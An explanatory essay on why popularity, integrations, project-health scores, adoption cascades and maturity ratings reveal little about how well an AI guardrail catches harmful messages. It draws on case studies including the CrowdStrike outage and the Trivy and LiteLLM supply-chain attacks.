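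When a guardrail is itself a model, the natural place to report its performance and limits is the model card, a short document that developers publish with the model. A useful card gives the size and source of the test set and the rates of missed harms and false alarms at the recommended setting. It also breaks the results down by language and type of harm, and names the version tested. General cautions, such as a warning that the model may make mistakes, are less useful because they apply to every guardrail.

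Shen and Sood draw on signalling theory, which holds that a signal is informative only if it is hard to produce without the quality it is meant to indicate. A long, polished manual is weaker evidence of a careful team than it was five years ago, because language models can now write one in minutes. Test results still take work to produce, since somebody has to collect and label the messages, and an outsider can catch a false figure by repeating the test.

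A project's README can also be false. In a study by He and colleagues, one README described a blockchain application, but the project's code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. The project had 111 stars, and at least 109 of them were suspected fakes.

### Integrations

An integration shows that two pieces of software can exchange data correctly. It may save the shop's engineers a week of work, and it suggests that the guardrail's maker and the other company expect customers to want both products. It isn't evidence about detection, because a guardrail that flags nothing could still connect correctly to other software.

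Being a platform's default boosts a tool's popularity the most. Suppose 10,000 companies run support assistants on the same cloud platform, which turns on its own guardrail for all of them. If 9,000 leave it on, the platform can truthfully advertise 9,000 corporate users, although perhaps only 50 of them ever compared it with another guardrail. If a small rival has 300 customers who all compared guardrails before choosing, their choices are better evidence of quality than the 9,000 companies' use of the default.

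A mediocre filter that is on by default protects customers better than an excellent one that the team never installs, and a large platform can pay people to maintain its default filter. But it is a mistake to count every user of a default as someone who chose it.

An integration also gives attackers a way in. A scanner that runs inside a team's build pipeline can often read the passwords and access keys the pipeline uses. The more pipelines include the scanner, the more an attacker gains by taking it over.

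### Upkeep and project-health scores

Engineers often check when a project's code last changed. OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, automates this check and 17 others, such as whether a second person reviews changes, whether the project specifies exact versions of its dependencies, and whether it has known security vulnerabilities. It scores each check from 0 to 10. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) gives the weights for the overall average: 10 for critical-risk checks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. A project that scored 10 on a high-risk check and 0 on a medium-risk one would average 75 ÷ 12.5 = 6 across those two.

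Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tested whether higher Scorecard scores go with better security in 146,951 npm packages. They paired packages that scored above the median with lower-scoring ones of similar size, age and popularity. The higher-scoring packages had on average 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities in their own code and the software they depend on. The overall mean was 16.4 and the median was 1. One of Scorecard's checks counts known vulnerabilities, which may explain part of the difference. An earlier study of 2,422 packages found that better practices went with more vulnerabilities, but Zahan and Williams attribute that result to the study's small and incomplete data.

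Zahan and Williams measured how long packages kept using a vulnerable component after a fixed version was available, and the results were mixed. A simple regression linked higher scores to faster updates. In the matched comparison, however, higher-scoring packages took about 75 days longer to update, when the average was roughly three years. Only 15% of the packages had the data needed for this test. Higher scores were associated with faster updates among newer, larger and more downloaded projects, but with slower updates among small, old ones.

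The individual checks can also mislead. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) notes that its vulnerability check gives a package with one exploitable flaw a 9 and a package with ten flaws that nobody can exploit a 0. A package with no reported flaws scores 10, though possibly only because nobody has looked for any.

The "Maintained" check gives its top score to projects with at least one change a week over the previous 90 days. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites a study in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0, as did 86.7% of packages in Zahan and Williams' npm data. Some of these packages are simply finished. In *Analyzing Maintenance Activities of Software Libraries*, Tsakpinis (2023) gives the example of escape-string-regexp, a small npm package that may never need another change, and notes that such projects often still have people who would step in if someone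 found a flaw.

A guardrail is less likely to be finished in this sense, because attackers find new phrasings and the models behind the guardrail change. A year without updates is therefore a worse sign in a guardrail than in a package that handles punctuation. Frequent updates don't prove that a guardrail is improving, though, because a team can change the code every week without measuring the detection rate. The vulnerabilities in all these studies are also security holes in the code, so a guardrail could score a perfect 10 and still let half of the shop's harmful messages through.

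### A trusted tool that broke: CrowdStrike, 2024

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but the effects were broad because of the kind of enterprises that use CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' computers to detect and stop attacks, would have scored high on nearly any measure of adoption.

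CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of detection rule that the company added in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Any rule that examined the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of its list and crash the computer.

CrowdStrike missed this error in several layers of testing. In all 12 automated test cases, the 21st field contained a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, so the sensor did not need to examine that field. The new rule type also passed a stress test, and the first rules sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked. On July 19, the company sent out a rule with a specific criterion in the 21st field instead of a wildcard. The program that checks rules before release was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it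 approved the rule. CrowdStrike did not release the rule in stages, though doing so could have limited the crash to a small group of machines.

The sensor also had an official certificate. CrowdStrike puts each new version through a Microsoft programme that includes extensive testing on Windows. Those tests use the rule files current at the time, so the certificate did not cover the later, faulty file that customers were running in July.

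Five months of successful use had shown that the sensor worked with rules that ignored the 21st field. Similarly, the shop would learn little about a guardrail's first week of Polish messages from its good record over a year of English ones. If CrowdStrike had published its test cases beforehand, a careful reader could in principle have spotted the gap. A statement of tested limits is meant to make such gaps visible. A buyer could also have asked whether updates went out in stages and whether customers could delay them. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases and gave customers more control after the incident. The same questions apply to hosted guardrails, because the provider may replace the underlying model without asking the customer.

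### Trusted tools that attackers took over: Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026

Trivy is a widely used free scanner that searches software for known security flaws. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in the setup of its build system and stole a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, which makes Trivy.

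The attackers also altered an integration that runs Trivy inside build pipelines on GitHub. Teams usually request such an integration by a version label, and whoever controls the project can move the label to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels to a program that stole passwords and keys and then ran the ordinary scan, so users saw the results they expected.

Checking the project's page wouldn't have helped much, because the attackers had copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions onto the malicious code, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to each poisoned version. Close inspection would have found signs of forgery, such as missing signatures, but few engineers inspect a version they have used for two years.

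LiteLLM was one of the affected projects. Its pipeline automatically installed the compromised scanner, and the attackers used a stolen token to publish the two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack exposed 2,500 organisations, possibly including Nvidia, AWS, Samsung and Salesforce. CloudSEK says the figures need independent verification. The article also puts the exposure at 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's timeline shows more than two and a half hours. A vendor could list companies like these as customers to persuade buyers that its tool is reliable.

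LiteLLM then adopted PyPI's recommended publishing method, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones. Seven months later attackers got in again by a different route, according to the company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). On May 27 somebody had accidentally put the master key to an experimental system in a public file. The company noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to reach a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. On October 21 the attacker published a malicious version through LiteLLM's release pipeline.

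Publishing a version had required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The company relaxed that rule the same week so that it could release updates more often. Any two engineers could then approve a release, and the attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. Wang adds that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the original rule anyway. The push for more frequent releases, which engineers tend to read as a sign of health, had weakened a safeguard.

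Both attacks involved weaknesses that Scorecard checks for. A badly configured build system, tokens with too many permissions and dependencies without fixed versions all lower a project's score, and each played a part in at least one of the attacks. Unlike a star count, a health score could therefore have given a buyer some warning of this kind of failure. But no automatic check of the code would have found a key that somebody forgot to cancel.

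### Repair, survival and abandonment

The attacks on LiteLLM are also the best argument for choosing popular tools. In March, a user reported the poisoned versions after one hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI received 13 reports in all. In October, the company noticed the malicious version after about 80 minutes, and PyPI froze it less than two hours after its release. The same problem in an obscure package might have gone unnoticed for weeks. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that blocks any version released less than, say, three days ago. It would have kept the shop from downloading the poisoned PyPI versions both times. A cooldown works because other people install the new version first and report problems, so it best protects users of popular tools.

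The shop gets quicker repairs with a popular guardrail, but popularity also attracts attackers, and a popular package spreads malware faster. In these attacks, criminals inserted malware into software that thousands of pipelines were already going to fetch. PyPI distinguishes this from the usual kind of attack, in which criminals upload a new package and hope that somebody installs it.

Users are much slower to find flaws that cause no visible trouble. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 482 packages used by 52 open language models, and 890 known vulnerabilities in those packages. The median vulnerability had existed for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed it, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Among the outside packages used by at least ten of the models, the median had 19,211 stars.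 The comparison with Python packages in general doesn't show that popularity slows discovery, because flaws can go undiscovered for longer in older packages. But it is evidence against the belief that thousands of users will soon find whatever is wrong. A missed harmful message is more like these flaws than like a crash, because it is harder to notice.

The remaining risk is that the maker stops work altogether. Tsakpinis describes two expensive options for a team whose library has a flaw and no active maintainers. The team can replace the library, or it can fix the flaw itself or pay somebody else to. A team that uses a hosted guardrail can only replace it, because the team never had the code. Company records and the number of active maintainers are more useful than popularity for judging this risk. The new owner of a guardrail start-up may keep the product, fold it into a larger platform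 or close it, so a recent acquisition is a reason to ask for a written commitment.

Stars and download counts are poor signs of whether a project is still maintained. An abandoned project keeps its stars, and thousands of automated pipelines may keep downloading it every night until someone changes their configuration. A team would learn more by reporting a small bug before adopting the tool and seeing whether anyone responds.

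## Why can a safety tool spread before anyone knows whether it works?

The online shop's engineers might choose a guardrail because many other companies use it, and those companies might have chosen it for the same reason. A guardrail can spread this way without anybody measuring how much it catches. Researchers studied how new products spread long before chatbots existed, mostly using examples like seed corn, medical drugs and solar panels, and much of what they found also applies to guardrails.

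### What makes people adopt something new

Diffusion is the process by which an innovation spreads through a group over time. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, drew on a literature of nearly 2,300 empirical studies to explain why some innovations spread faster than others. Five attributes matter most:

| Attribute | Meaning | What the shop might see in a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than what it replaces | The promise of fewer harmful messages and less work for staff |
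| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, experience and needs | A connection to the cloud platform the shop already uses |
| Complexity | How hard it seems to understand and use (this slows adoption) | One line of code, or a long policy that somebody has to write |
| Trialability | How easily people can try it on a small scale | A free account and an afternoon of testing |
| Observability | How easily other people can see its results | A dashboard that counts blocked messages |

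All five attributes concern what potential adopters perceive, which may differ from what an expert would measure. A guardrail that catches half of all harmful messages can therefore do well on all five. Compatibility and complexity depend very little on how well it detects those messages. Relative advantage should depend on detection, but the shop has to judge that advantage before it has any detection figures of its own. UF/IFAS's *Planned Behavior Change*, a university guide to the theory, ranks relative advantage and compatibility as the two most influential attributes.

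Trials are less informative for guardrails than for crops. In a study of Iowa farmers that Rogers cites, every farmer who adopted hybrid corn had first planted it on a small scale. A farmer can weigh the harvest from a test plot. If the shop runs a guardrail on a tenth of its traffic for a week, the guardrail will check about 25,000 messages, about 25 of them harmful. The engineers will soon learn whether the guardrail is slow, but to learn how many of the 25 it missed, they would have to read the messages it let through.

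Observability can even be misleading. The shop's candidate guardrail would flag 10,890 messages a month, which would look impressive on a dashboard, but most of those messages are harmless. If the false-positive rate doubled, the number of flagged messages would nearly double too.

Relative advantage also includes prestige. Rogers describes the Harvestore, a navy-blue silo of steel and glass that cost $30,000 to $70,000 and displayed its maker's name. Most agricultural experts recommended a cheaper type, but many American farmers bought Harvestores, and some bought two. Similarly, a guardrail that does very little still benefits a company that can tell its customers it has "enterprise-grade AI protection."

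Most people give test results little weight when they decide whether to adopt something new. Rogers found that the first adopters pay some attention to scientific studies of an innovation, but that most people rely on the opinions of others like themselves who already use it. Adoption often takes off once about 10–25% of a group uses the innovation, because by then most people know somebody to ask. Rogers acknowledges a weakness in most of this research, which is that it measured what people thought of an innovation after it had spread. Someone who has already bought a guardrail, for example, has a reason to remember it as a clear improvement.

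### A benefit that nobody sees

A guardrail is what Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, calls a preventive innovation, something people adopt now to avoid something unwanted later. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. If a family installs an alarm and nobody breaks in, the family can't tell whether the alarm scared a burglar away or no burglar ever came. The shop has the same problem with its guardrail. If the assistant reveals a customer's address once a year on average with a useless guardrail in place, the shop still has about a 37% chance of getting through its first year without a leak.

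Rogers concluded that preventive innovations spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. In one of his cases, Peru's public health service tried to persuade villagers to boil their drinking water. The campaign failed, and one difficulty was that the villagers did not understand the germ theory behind the advice. Boiling water does prevent disease, but the villagers could not see this benefit, which held back adoption.

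When users can't see whether a guardrail works, they have less reason to adopt it, but also less reason to drop it. A useless guardrail may therefore still spread if something else leads companies to adopt it, such as a default setting or a nervous manager.

### How developers take up security tools

The closest evidence on what that "something else" might be comes from security tools, which are also preventive. They help developers find and fix vulnerabilities in their code. Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill (2014) interviewed 42 professional developers about the security tools they had heard of. *Software search is not a science, even among scientists* (2016) lists how the developers had heard of these tools. Eighteen mentioned a co-worker's recommendation, six a requirement from management and six a conference. Only four mentioned a vendor, and three a tool's official website.

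*Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) ran a survey in two rounds to find out which influences on adoption matter most. The first round went to developers at 14 companies, and 130 of the 194 who answered the question about use said they never or almost never used security tools. To find more users, the researchers then surveyed five mailing lists for users of such tools. They discarded 313 responses that took less than five minutes, because many seemed to come from automated programs. Of the 61 responses they kept, 59 were from people who used security tools.

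Respondents rated how far they agreed with various statements on a five-point scale. The table shows how much the odds of using security tools rose with each extra point of agreement:

| Statement (paraphrased) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 |
| They are, or would be, cost-effective | 3.95 |
| People here who use them have more prestige | 3.16 |
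| Security is very important for the software I work on | 1.49 |
| Insecure software would cause problems for our customers | 1.46 |

For a developer with a 50% chance of using security tools, one more point of agreement with the statement about seeing others use them would correspond to a chance of about 82%, compared with only about 60% for one more point on the importance of security. Seeing others use the tools remained the strongest predictor when the researchers put all the statements into one model.

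These are correlations, and the causation may sometimes be reversed, since people who use a tool have more chances to see colleagues use it. A bigger problem is that most of the non-users came from companies and many of the users from mailing lists, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing people who were recruited differently. I trust the rough order of the influences more than the exact numbers.

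None of the 39 statements that predicted use is about whether a tool finds vulnerabilities. A developer could agree strongly with all the favourable statements while using a tool that misses most vulnerabilities.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that other people's choices matter, although it involved ordinary computer users. *Increasing security sensitivity with social proof* reports that 50,000 Facebook users were each shown one of eight announcements about the site's security features. Seven announcements mentioned other people's use of the features. Simply telling people how many of their friends used the features made them more interested.

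Mihelič, Hovelja and Vrhovec (2025) surveyed 463 people who work in software development for *Factors influencing the adoption of secure software engineering practices*, the closest thing to a later check on the developer survey. It isn't a direct replication, because they asked about secure practices in general, and about intentions rather than behaviour. Among the 202 people with no experience of such practices, the strongest predictor of intending to use them was a sense that people who mattered to them wanted them to. Among the 261 with at least a year's experience, that pressure had no detectable effect, and their own attitude was the strongest predictor.

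This suggests that people adopt under social pressure and then make up their own minds. But they don't seem to have learned much about the benefit from experience. The experienced group scored higher on every other measure, including how easy they found the practices, yet both groups rated the practices' usefulness almost the same, at 4.27 and 4.23 out of 5. This is only weak evidence, because the scores were already high and the groups were different people rather than the same people before and after gaining experience.

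### How a wrong choice becomes the standard

Copying can spread a bad tool even if every team is sensible and wants the best tool. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simple model to show how this can happen.

A new guardrail is either good or bad, with equal probability. Teams decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each team runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each team can also see what every earlier team decided, but not how their trials went.

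1. The first team follows its own trial.
2. The second team can work out the first team's result from its decision. If its own trial agrees, it does the same. If not, the evidence is tied and it flips a coin.
3. Suppose the first two teams both adopted. That happens 59.5% of the time if the guardrail is good and 19.5% of the time if it is bad, so the odds are about 3 to 1 that it is good. If the third team's own trial goes badly, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1. That still favours adopting, so the third team ignores its trial and adopts.
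4. The fourth team knows that the third would have adopted whatever its trial showed. It learns nothing from the third team's decision, is in exactly the same position, and adopts too. So does everyone after it.

This is an informational cascade. The same thing happens in reverse if the first two teams reject the guardrail. If they disagree, the third team is back where the first one started. The probabilities for a 70% trial are:

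| Teams so far | Settled on the right choice | Not settled | Settled on the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 21.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 4.4% | 23.6% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 0.04% | 24.7% |

In the long run, the probability of settling on the wrong choice is (2 − p)(1 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)], where p is the accuracy of each trial. For p = 0.7, the probability is 0.39 ÷ 1.58, or 24.7%.

A team that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time. Following the crowd in a cascade is only a little better, however big the crowd is, because 10,000 adopters are no better evidence than the two who started it. Pooling the trial results would help far more. If 11 teams shared their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. With 101 teams, they would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

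The model assumes that teams decide in a fixed order, that the guardrail is equally valuable to all of them, and that their trials are independent and equally accurate. It also assumes that no team learns how well the guardrail worked for earlier adopters. Most of these assumptions don't hold for real teams. A guardrail that suits an English-language bank may not suit a shop with Polish customers. If every team tries the same ten prompts from the maker's quick-start guide, their trials are hardly independent, and pooling the results would add little. Teams can also see who adopted a guardrail much more easily than who tried it and rejected it. People in laboratory versions of the game often go against the crowd, so real cascades are probably less tidy than the model predicts.

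Making one team slightly better informed can make the whole market wrong more often. Suppose a well-known bank decides first, and its trials are right 71% of the time, slightly more often than other teams' trials. Every later team then does better to copy the bank than to trust its own trial, so the whole market is right 71% of the time, instead of the 75% it would reach if the bank were no better informed than the others. Pastine and Pastine likewise found that more accurate signals don't always make a wrong cascade less likely.

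### What a public test can change

A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can break it. Suppose thousands of teams have adopted the guardrail, and then someone publishes a test in which it does badly. The test is right only 65% of the time, less often than one team's private trial. The odds that the guardrail is good fall from about 3 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. A team whose own trial goes badly now puts the chance that the guardrail is good at 41% and rejects it, while a team whose trial goes well still adopts it. Each team's decision depends on its own trial again, so later teams can learn from that decision.

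Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated the effect of repeated public information. If trials are right 75% of the time, the thousandth team has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade when nobody publishes anything. That chance rises to 86% with an average of one public result per thousand teams and to 98% with ten, even though each public result is only as accurate as one team's trial.

In this model, public information helps everyone once a cascade has started, but a poor-quality result released before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because it influences the early adopters and makes their decisions less informative. A sloppy benchmark published on the day of a guardrail's launch could have this effect.

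### Copying to avoid blame

Test results have less effect on people who adopt a tool for other reasons. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations become alike partly because they copy one another when they are uncertain, and partly because of outside pressure and shared professional norms. Eric Abrahamson later argued that such imitation can spread inefficient management techniques as well as good ones, and both arguments can hold even when managers are sensible.

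Economists have also described managers who follow others to protect their own standing. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Scharfstein and Stein, in which a manager protects a reputation for ability by copying an earlier manager's decision, and by Zwiebel, in which managers stick to inferior industry standards because their employers judge them against their peers. For the same reason, the shop's head of security might choose the market leader over a little-known guardrail that did better in the shop's own test. If the chosen guardrail then missed a serious leak, the head of security could more easily defend having picked the one that everyone uses.

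A published test might not change this decision, because the head of security may already know which guardrail is better. The test would help more if customers, insurers or directors also read it, because choosing the market leader would then be harder to defend. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity gets stronger as more people join when it comes from penalties or from the benefits of using what others use, but a cascade doesn't, because later adopters add no information.

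### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Sellers respond to what buyers can see. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. To use made-up figures, suppose a good guardrail costs its maker $5,000 a month per customer and is worth $6,000 to the buyer, while a bad one costs $1,000 and is worth $2,000. If half the guardrails on sale are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $4,000. The makers of good guardrails lose money at that price and leave the market. Only bad ones remain, and once buyers realise this, they will pay no more than $2,000.

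Many guardrails are free, so price may matter less than what their makers choose to work on. If customers can see integrations but not detection rates, a maker with six engineers will win more customers by adding integrations than by raising the detection rate from 80% to 90%.

Some evidence shows that buyers are unsure about quality. The AI Alliance's members distrusted the available benchmarks, and many buyers of red-teaming services struggle to tell rigorous suppliers from superficial ones. In the first round of Witschey and colleagues' survey, the typical developer trusted what a colleague or manager said about a security tool but distrusted advertisements. This evidence doesn't show that bad guardrails drive out good ones, because none of it compares detection rates with prices or sales over time.

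Unlike the buyer of a second-hand car, the buyer of a guardrail can measure much of its quality by running it on labelled messages. The quality stays hidden mainly because labelling takes time and each buyer hopes somebody else has done it.

### When copying makes sense

Copying other people is often reasonable. The shop has a few engineers, while a bank may have a whole team for AI security, so the bank's choice could be better informed than one the shop could make in a week. Even in the cascade model, copying works better than relying only on one's own trial. Adopters can also change their minds after using a tool. Zvi Griliches, an economist who studied hybrid corn, found that profitability explained about 30% of the variation in how fast American farmers adopted it, and believed that economic factors would determine adoption in the long run. Rogers thought Griliches overstated the role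 of economic factors, but agreed that profit mattered.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case that shows how quickly users can correct a mistake. In a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers, a new hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse.

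The growers could taste the problem, but the problem that users notice with a guardrail is the false positive. A rival to the shop's candidate might catch 50% of harmful messages and wrongly block 0.1% of harmless ones. Each month the rival would wrongly block 999 messages and miss 500 harmful ones, while the candidate would wrongly block 9,990 and miss 100. If the shop learns mainly from complaints by blocked customers, it will prefer the rival. Learning from use can therefore move a whole market towards guardrails that block few harmless messages but miss many harmful ones.

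Other companies' experience is a better guide when failures are visible. The shop can learn from them whether a guardrail is fast, stays online and costs what the maker said it would. It can also learn about detection from a company that has measured it, provided that company's traffic resembles the shop's. If a retailer has labelled 2,000 messages from its own Polish and English customers, the shop should ask for its results as well as its decision, and which guardrails it tried and dropped.

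## What does a maturity level certify?

A buyer who can't test a guardrail or talk to other companies that have tried it may look for a maturity level instead. This is a number or word that sums up how someone judged a product, project or company against a list of criteria.

Suppose the online shop reads in a brochure that a guardrail's technology is at readiness level 9, that the open-source project behind it has "graduated", and that the company selling it has reached level 3 in software security. If all three claims are true, a finished version has worked in real use somewhere, a foundation considers the project stable and widely used, and the company follows certain practices when it writes software, but the shop still wouldn't know how many harmful messages the guardrail catches.

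### NASA's readiness levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989. NASA expanded the scale to nine levels in the 1990s, and other government bodies and industries later adopted it.

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines each level and lists the evidence that a technology needs to complete it. For software, the levels are roughly these:

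1. Researchers have published the basic principles in a peer-reviewed paper.
2. Somebody has described an application and argued that it is feasible and useful, without proof.
3. Experiments on separate pieces of software support the key predictions.
4. The essential components work together in a laboratory.
5. The whole system works from end to end in an environment like the intended one.
6. A prototype handles realistic problems at full scale.
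7. A prototype with all the key functions works in the operational environment.
8. The finished system, with complete documentation, passes its tests in simulated operation.
9. The finished system has operated successfully in the real environment.

From level 4 to level 8, the evidence is a documented test in which the technology performed as its engineers had predicted. This is far more demanding than a star count, but the scale doesn't specify how good the performance has to be. If a guardrail's makers predict a detection rate of 40% and then measure 40%, the guardrail can move up a level. This matters less for spacecraft, because the mission determines what each part must do. A thruster too weak to reach orbit is useless even if its makers predicted its thrust accurately. A guardrail has no such requirement unless the shop writes one.

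Level 9 requires documented results from the actual mission. Engineers can usually tell whether a spacecraft reached its destination, but a guardrail's records don't show which harmful messages it missed. A vendor could therefore claim level 9 in good faith without knowing what share of harmful messages its guardrail catches in use.

A level also means little without a named environment. A bank's guardrail may be at level 9 for English-speaking account holders but only at level 4 for the shop's Polish customers, because nobody has tried it on messages like theirs.

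### Levels for machine learning

A machine learning system can get worse when the data it receives change, even if its code stays the same. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts NASA's scale with this in mind, using ten levels from 0 (an idea) to 9 (a system in use). Each level ends with a review. The head of the research team reviews the work at level 0, and by level 8 the reviewers represent everyone with a stake in the product.

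The data requirements become stricter too. At level 1, a small sample or synthetic data is enough. Level 4 requires real, representative data from the intended application, and the team should report measures such as precision and the detection rate, plus figures that matter to users, such as the number of false positives. By level 6, the team also collects adversarial examples, which are inputs made to fool the model. At level 7, it sets up a "golden dataset", a fixed set of examples for comparing each new version with the last. Level 8 adds trials close to real use, such as shadow mode, in which the system processes live data but its output has no effect. At level 9, the team monitors the deployed system for changes in the data and in its performance.

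For the shop, the golden dataset might be 2,000 labelled messages from its own customers. In shadow mode, the guardrail would classify live messages without blocking any, and the engineers would compare its labels with their own.

Lavin and colleagues rate a whole system at the level of its least mature part. A support assistant with a level 9 guardrail and an untried refund feature is therefore immature. They also require any change to a deployed component to go back to level 7 or earlier. AWS automatically updates the models underneath its guardrails, so under this rule each update returns a customer's guardrail to level 7 or earlier, even if the customer doesn't notice the update.

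Each technology also gets a "TRL card", a summary that the team updates during development. An example card for a tool that analyses images of brain tissue puts it at level 4 and gives an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main brain cancers. It also lists the tool's limits: the model would need retraining if the source of the images changed, a human expert must take part, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. A hospital would learn much more from these limits than from the level.

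Other researchers have added criteria that NASA's scale lacks. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on rating AI readiness automatically, describes an "AI Readiness Level". The defence experts its developers interviewed considered NASA's scale ineffective for AI. To advance on the new scale, a technology must meet minimum thresholds in five areas: alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. In case studies, commercially mature products at NASA's level 9 scored as low as 1 on the new scale. A rating depends heavily on the criteria, but the case studies don't establish that products with low scores later fail more often.

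### Project stages and radars

Ratings of open-source projects mostly indicate whether people can depend on a project to remain stable and continue. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software for running applications in the cloud, sorts active projects into three stages. Sandbox projects are experimental. Incubating projects change less abruptly and are gaining users. Graduated projects are stable and widely used in production. CNCF archives projects that are inactive or that it no longer recommends.

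To enter the Sandbox, a project needs an approved licence and at least three maintainers from at least two employers. To move up, it submits evidence and names five to seven adopters willing to be interviewed. A member of CNCF's Technical Oversight Committee examines the project and talks to adopters. After a week of internal comments and two weeks of public comments, the committee votes, and promotion requires a two-thirds majority. CNCF tells projects to expect the process to take five to fifteen months.

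A long interview with a company that runs the software every day can reveal problems that download counts would not. But the project suggests whom to interview, so the committee is unlikely to hear from a company that tried the software and stopped using it. The committee can also refuse to graduate a project that appears to meet the criteria. CNCF cautions that different projects' maturity isn't "measurable against one another", so two Graduated projects may have little in common beyond the committee's approval.

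OWASP, the non-profit behind the red-teaming buyers' guide, rates its own projects. Its *Project Handbook*, still marked as a draft, describes Incubator projects as experimental, Lab projects as reliable for most uses but in need of polish, and Production projects as highly reliable and well documented. Some projects also carry the label "Flagship", which marks their strategic importance to OWASP, not a higher level of maturity.

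Technology radars rate tools by the experience of people who have used them. The best known, *Technology Radar* (2026) from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, appears twice a year and places each item in one of four rings. "Adopt" items are ones a company should seriously consider using. "Trial" items are ready for use but less proven, "Assess" items deserve a close look, and "Caution" items are ones to be wary of or avoid. A board of senior technologists decides the placements. The suggestions they bring usually come from conversations in the company's offices, according to Thoughtworks' account of one meeting.

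The April 2026 edition of Thoughtworks' *Technology Radar* put DeepEval, a framework for evaluating LLM applications, in its Trial ring. It put Bloom, an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as flattery, in its Assess ring. Thoughtworks warns that Bloom's judge model may have blind spots and suggests using several judges. Agent Scan, which searches the add-ons of AI agents for security risks, was also in Assess. Thoughtworks tells teams to check its false-positive rate in their own environment before they let it block a release. This advice is more useful than the ring because teams can learn from it what still needs to be measured.

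For a radar published in November 2025, CNCF (2025) surveyed more than 300 developers, who ranked AI tools for maturity, usefulness and reliability. Individual quirks affect a survey of this size less than they affect a small board's judgment, but the survey can't correct for something that none of the developers measured.

### Rating NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is a free toolkit from NVIDIA for writing rules that a chatbot's conversations must follow. NVIDIA says Amdocs, which supplies software to telephone companies, uses it to handle customer conversations. *NeMo Guardrails Trial*, an assessment by the small consultancy Rubinlake, also lists Cerence AI's in-car assistants and tools for store staff at the retailer Lowe's. The toolkit would rate highly on NASA's scale because companies are running finished software in real products, which fits the description of level 9. A strict rater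 might stop at level 8, because level 9 also requires documented results from that use. NVIDIA quotes an Amdocs executive who calls such technologies "essential", but this endorsement doesn't document any results.

The same toolkit might not qualify for the Sandbox, CNCF's lowest stage, which is meant for experiments. Its Apache 2.0 licence is acceptable, but CNCF would reject the application if all the maintainers work for NVIDIA. The rule is sensible, since a project that depends on one company can be abandoned when that company loses interest, but it doesn't test whether the guardrail works. A guardrail can therefore be ineligible even if large companies use it every day.

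Thoughtworks' *NeMo Guardrails* (2025) records that the toolkit entered the radar at Assess in April 2024, moved to Trial in April 2025 and reached Adopt that November. Thoughtworks moved it to Trial because of its growing features and increased use in production, and also praised its better documentation and new integrations. It moved the toolkit to Adopt because of steady adoption, more features and "maturing coverage of common LLM vulnerabilities". Coverage is the reason closest to efficacy, but it describes the kinds of attack the toolkit addresses, not how many it stops, and no entry gives a detection rate.

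Five months later, the toolkit was missing from the April 2026 edition of the radar. Thoughtworks drops items that haven't moved recently to make room for new ones, and says this is no judgement on their value. But an engineer looking there for an approved guardrail could easily have taken the toolkit's absence as a judgement against it.

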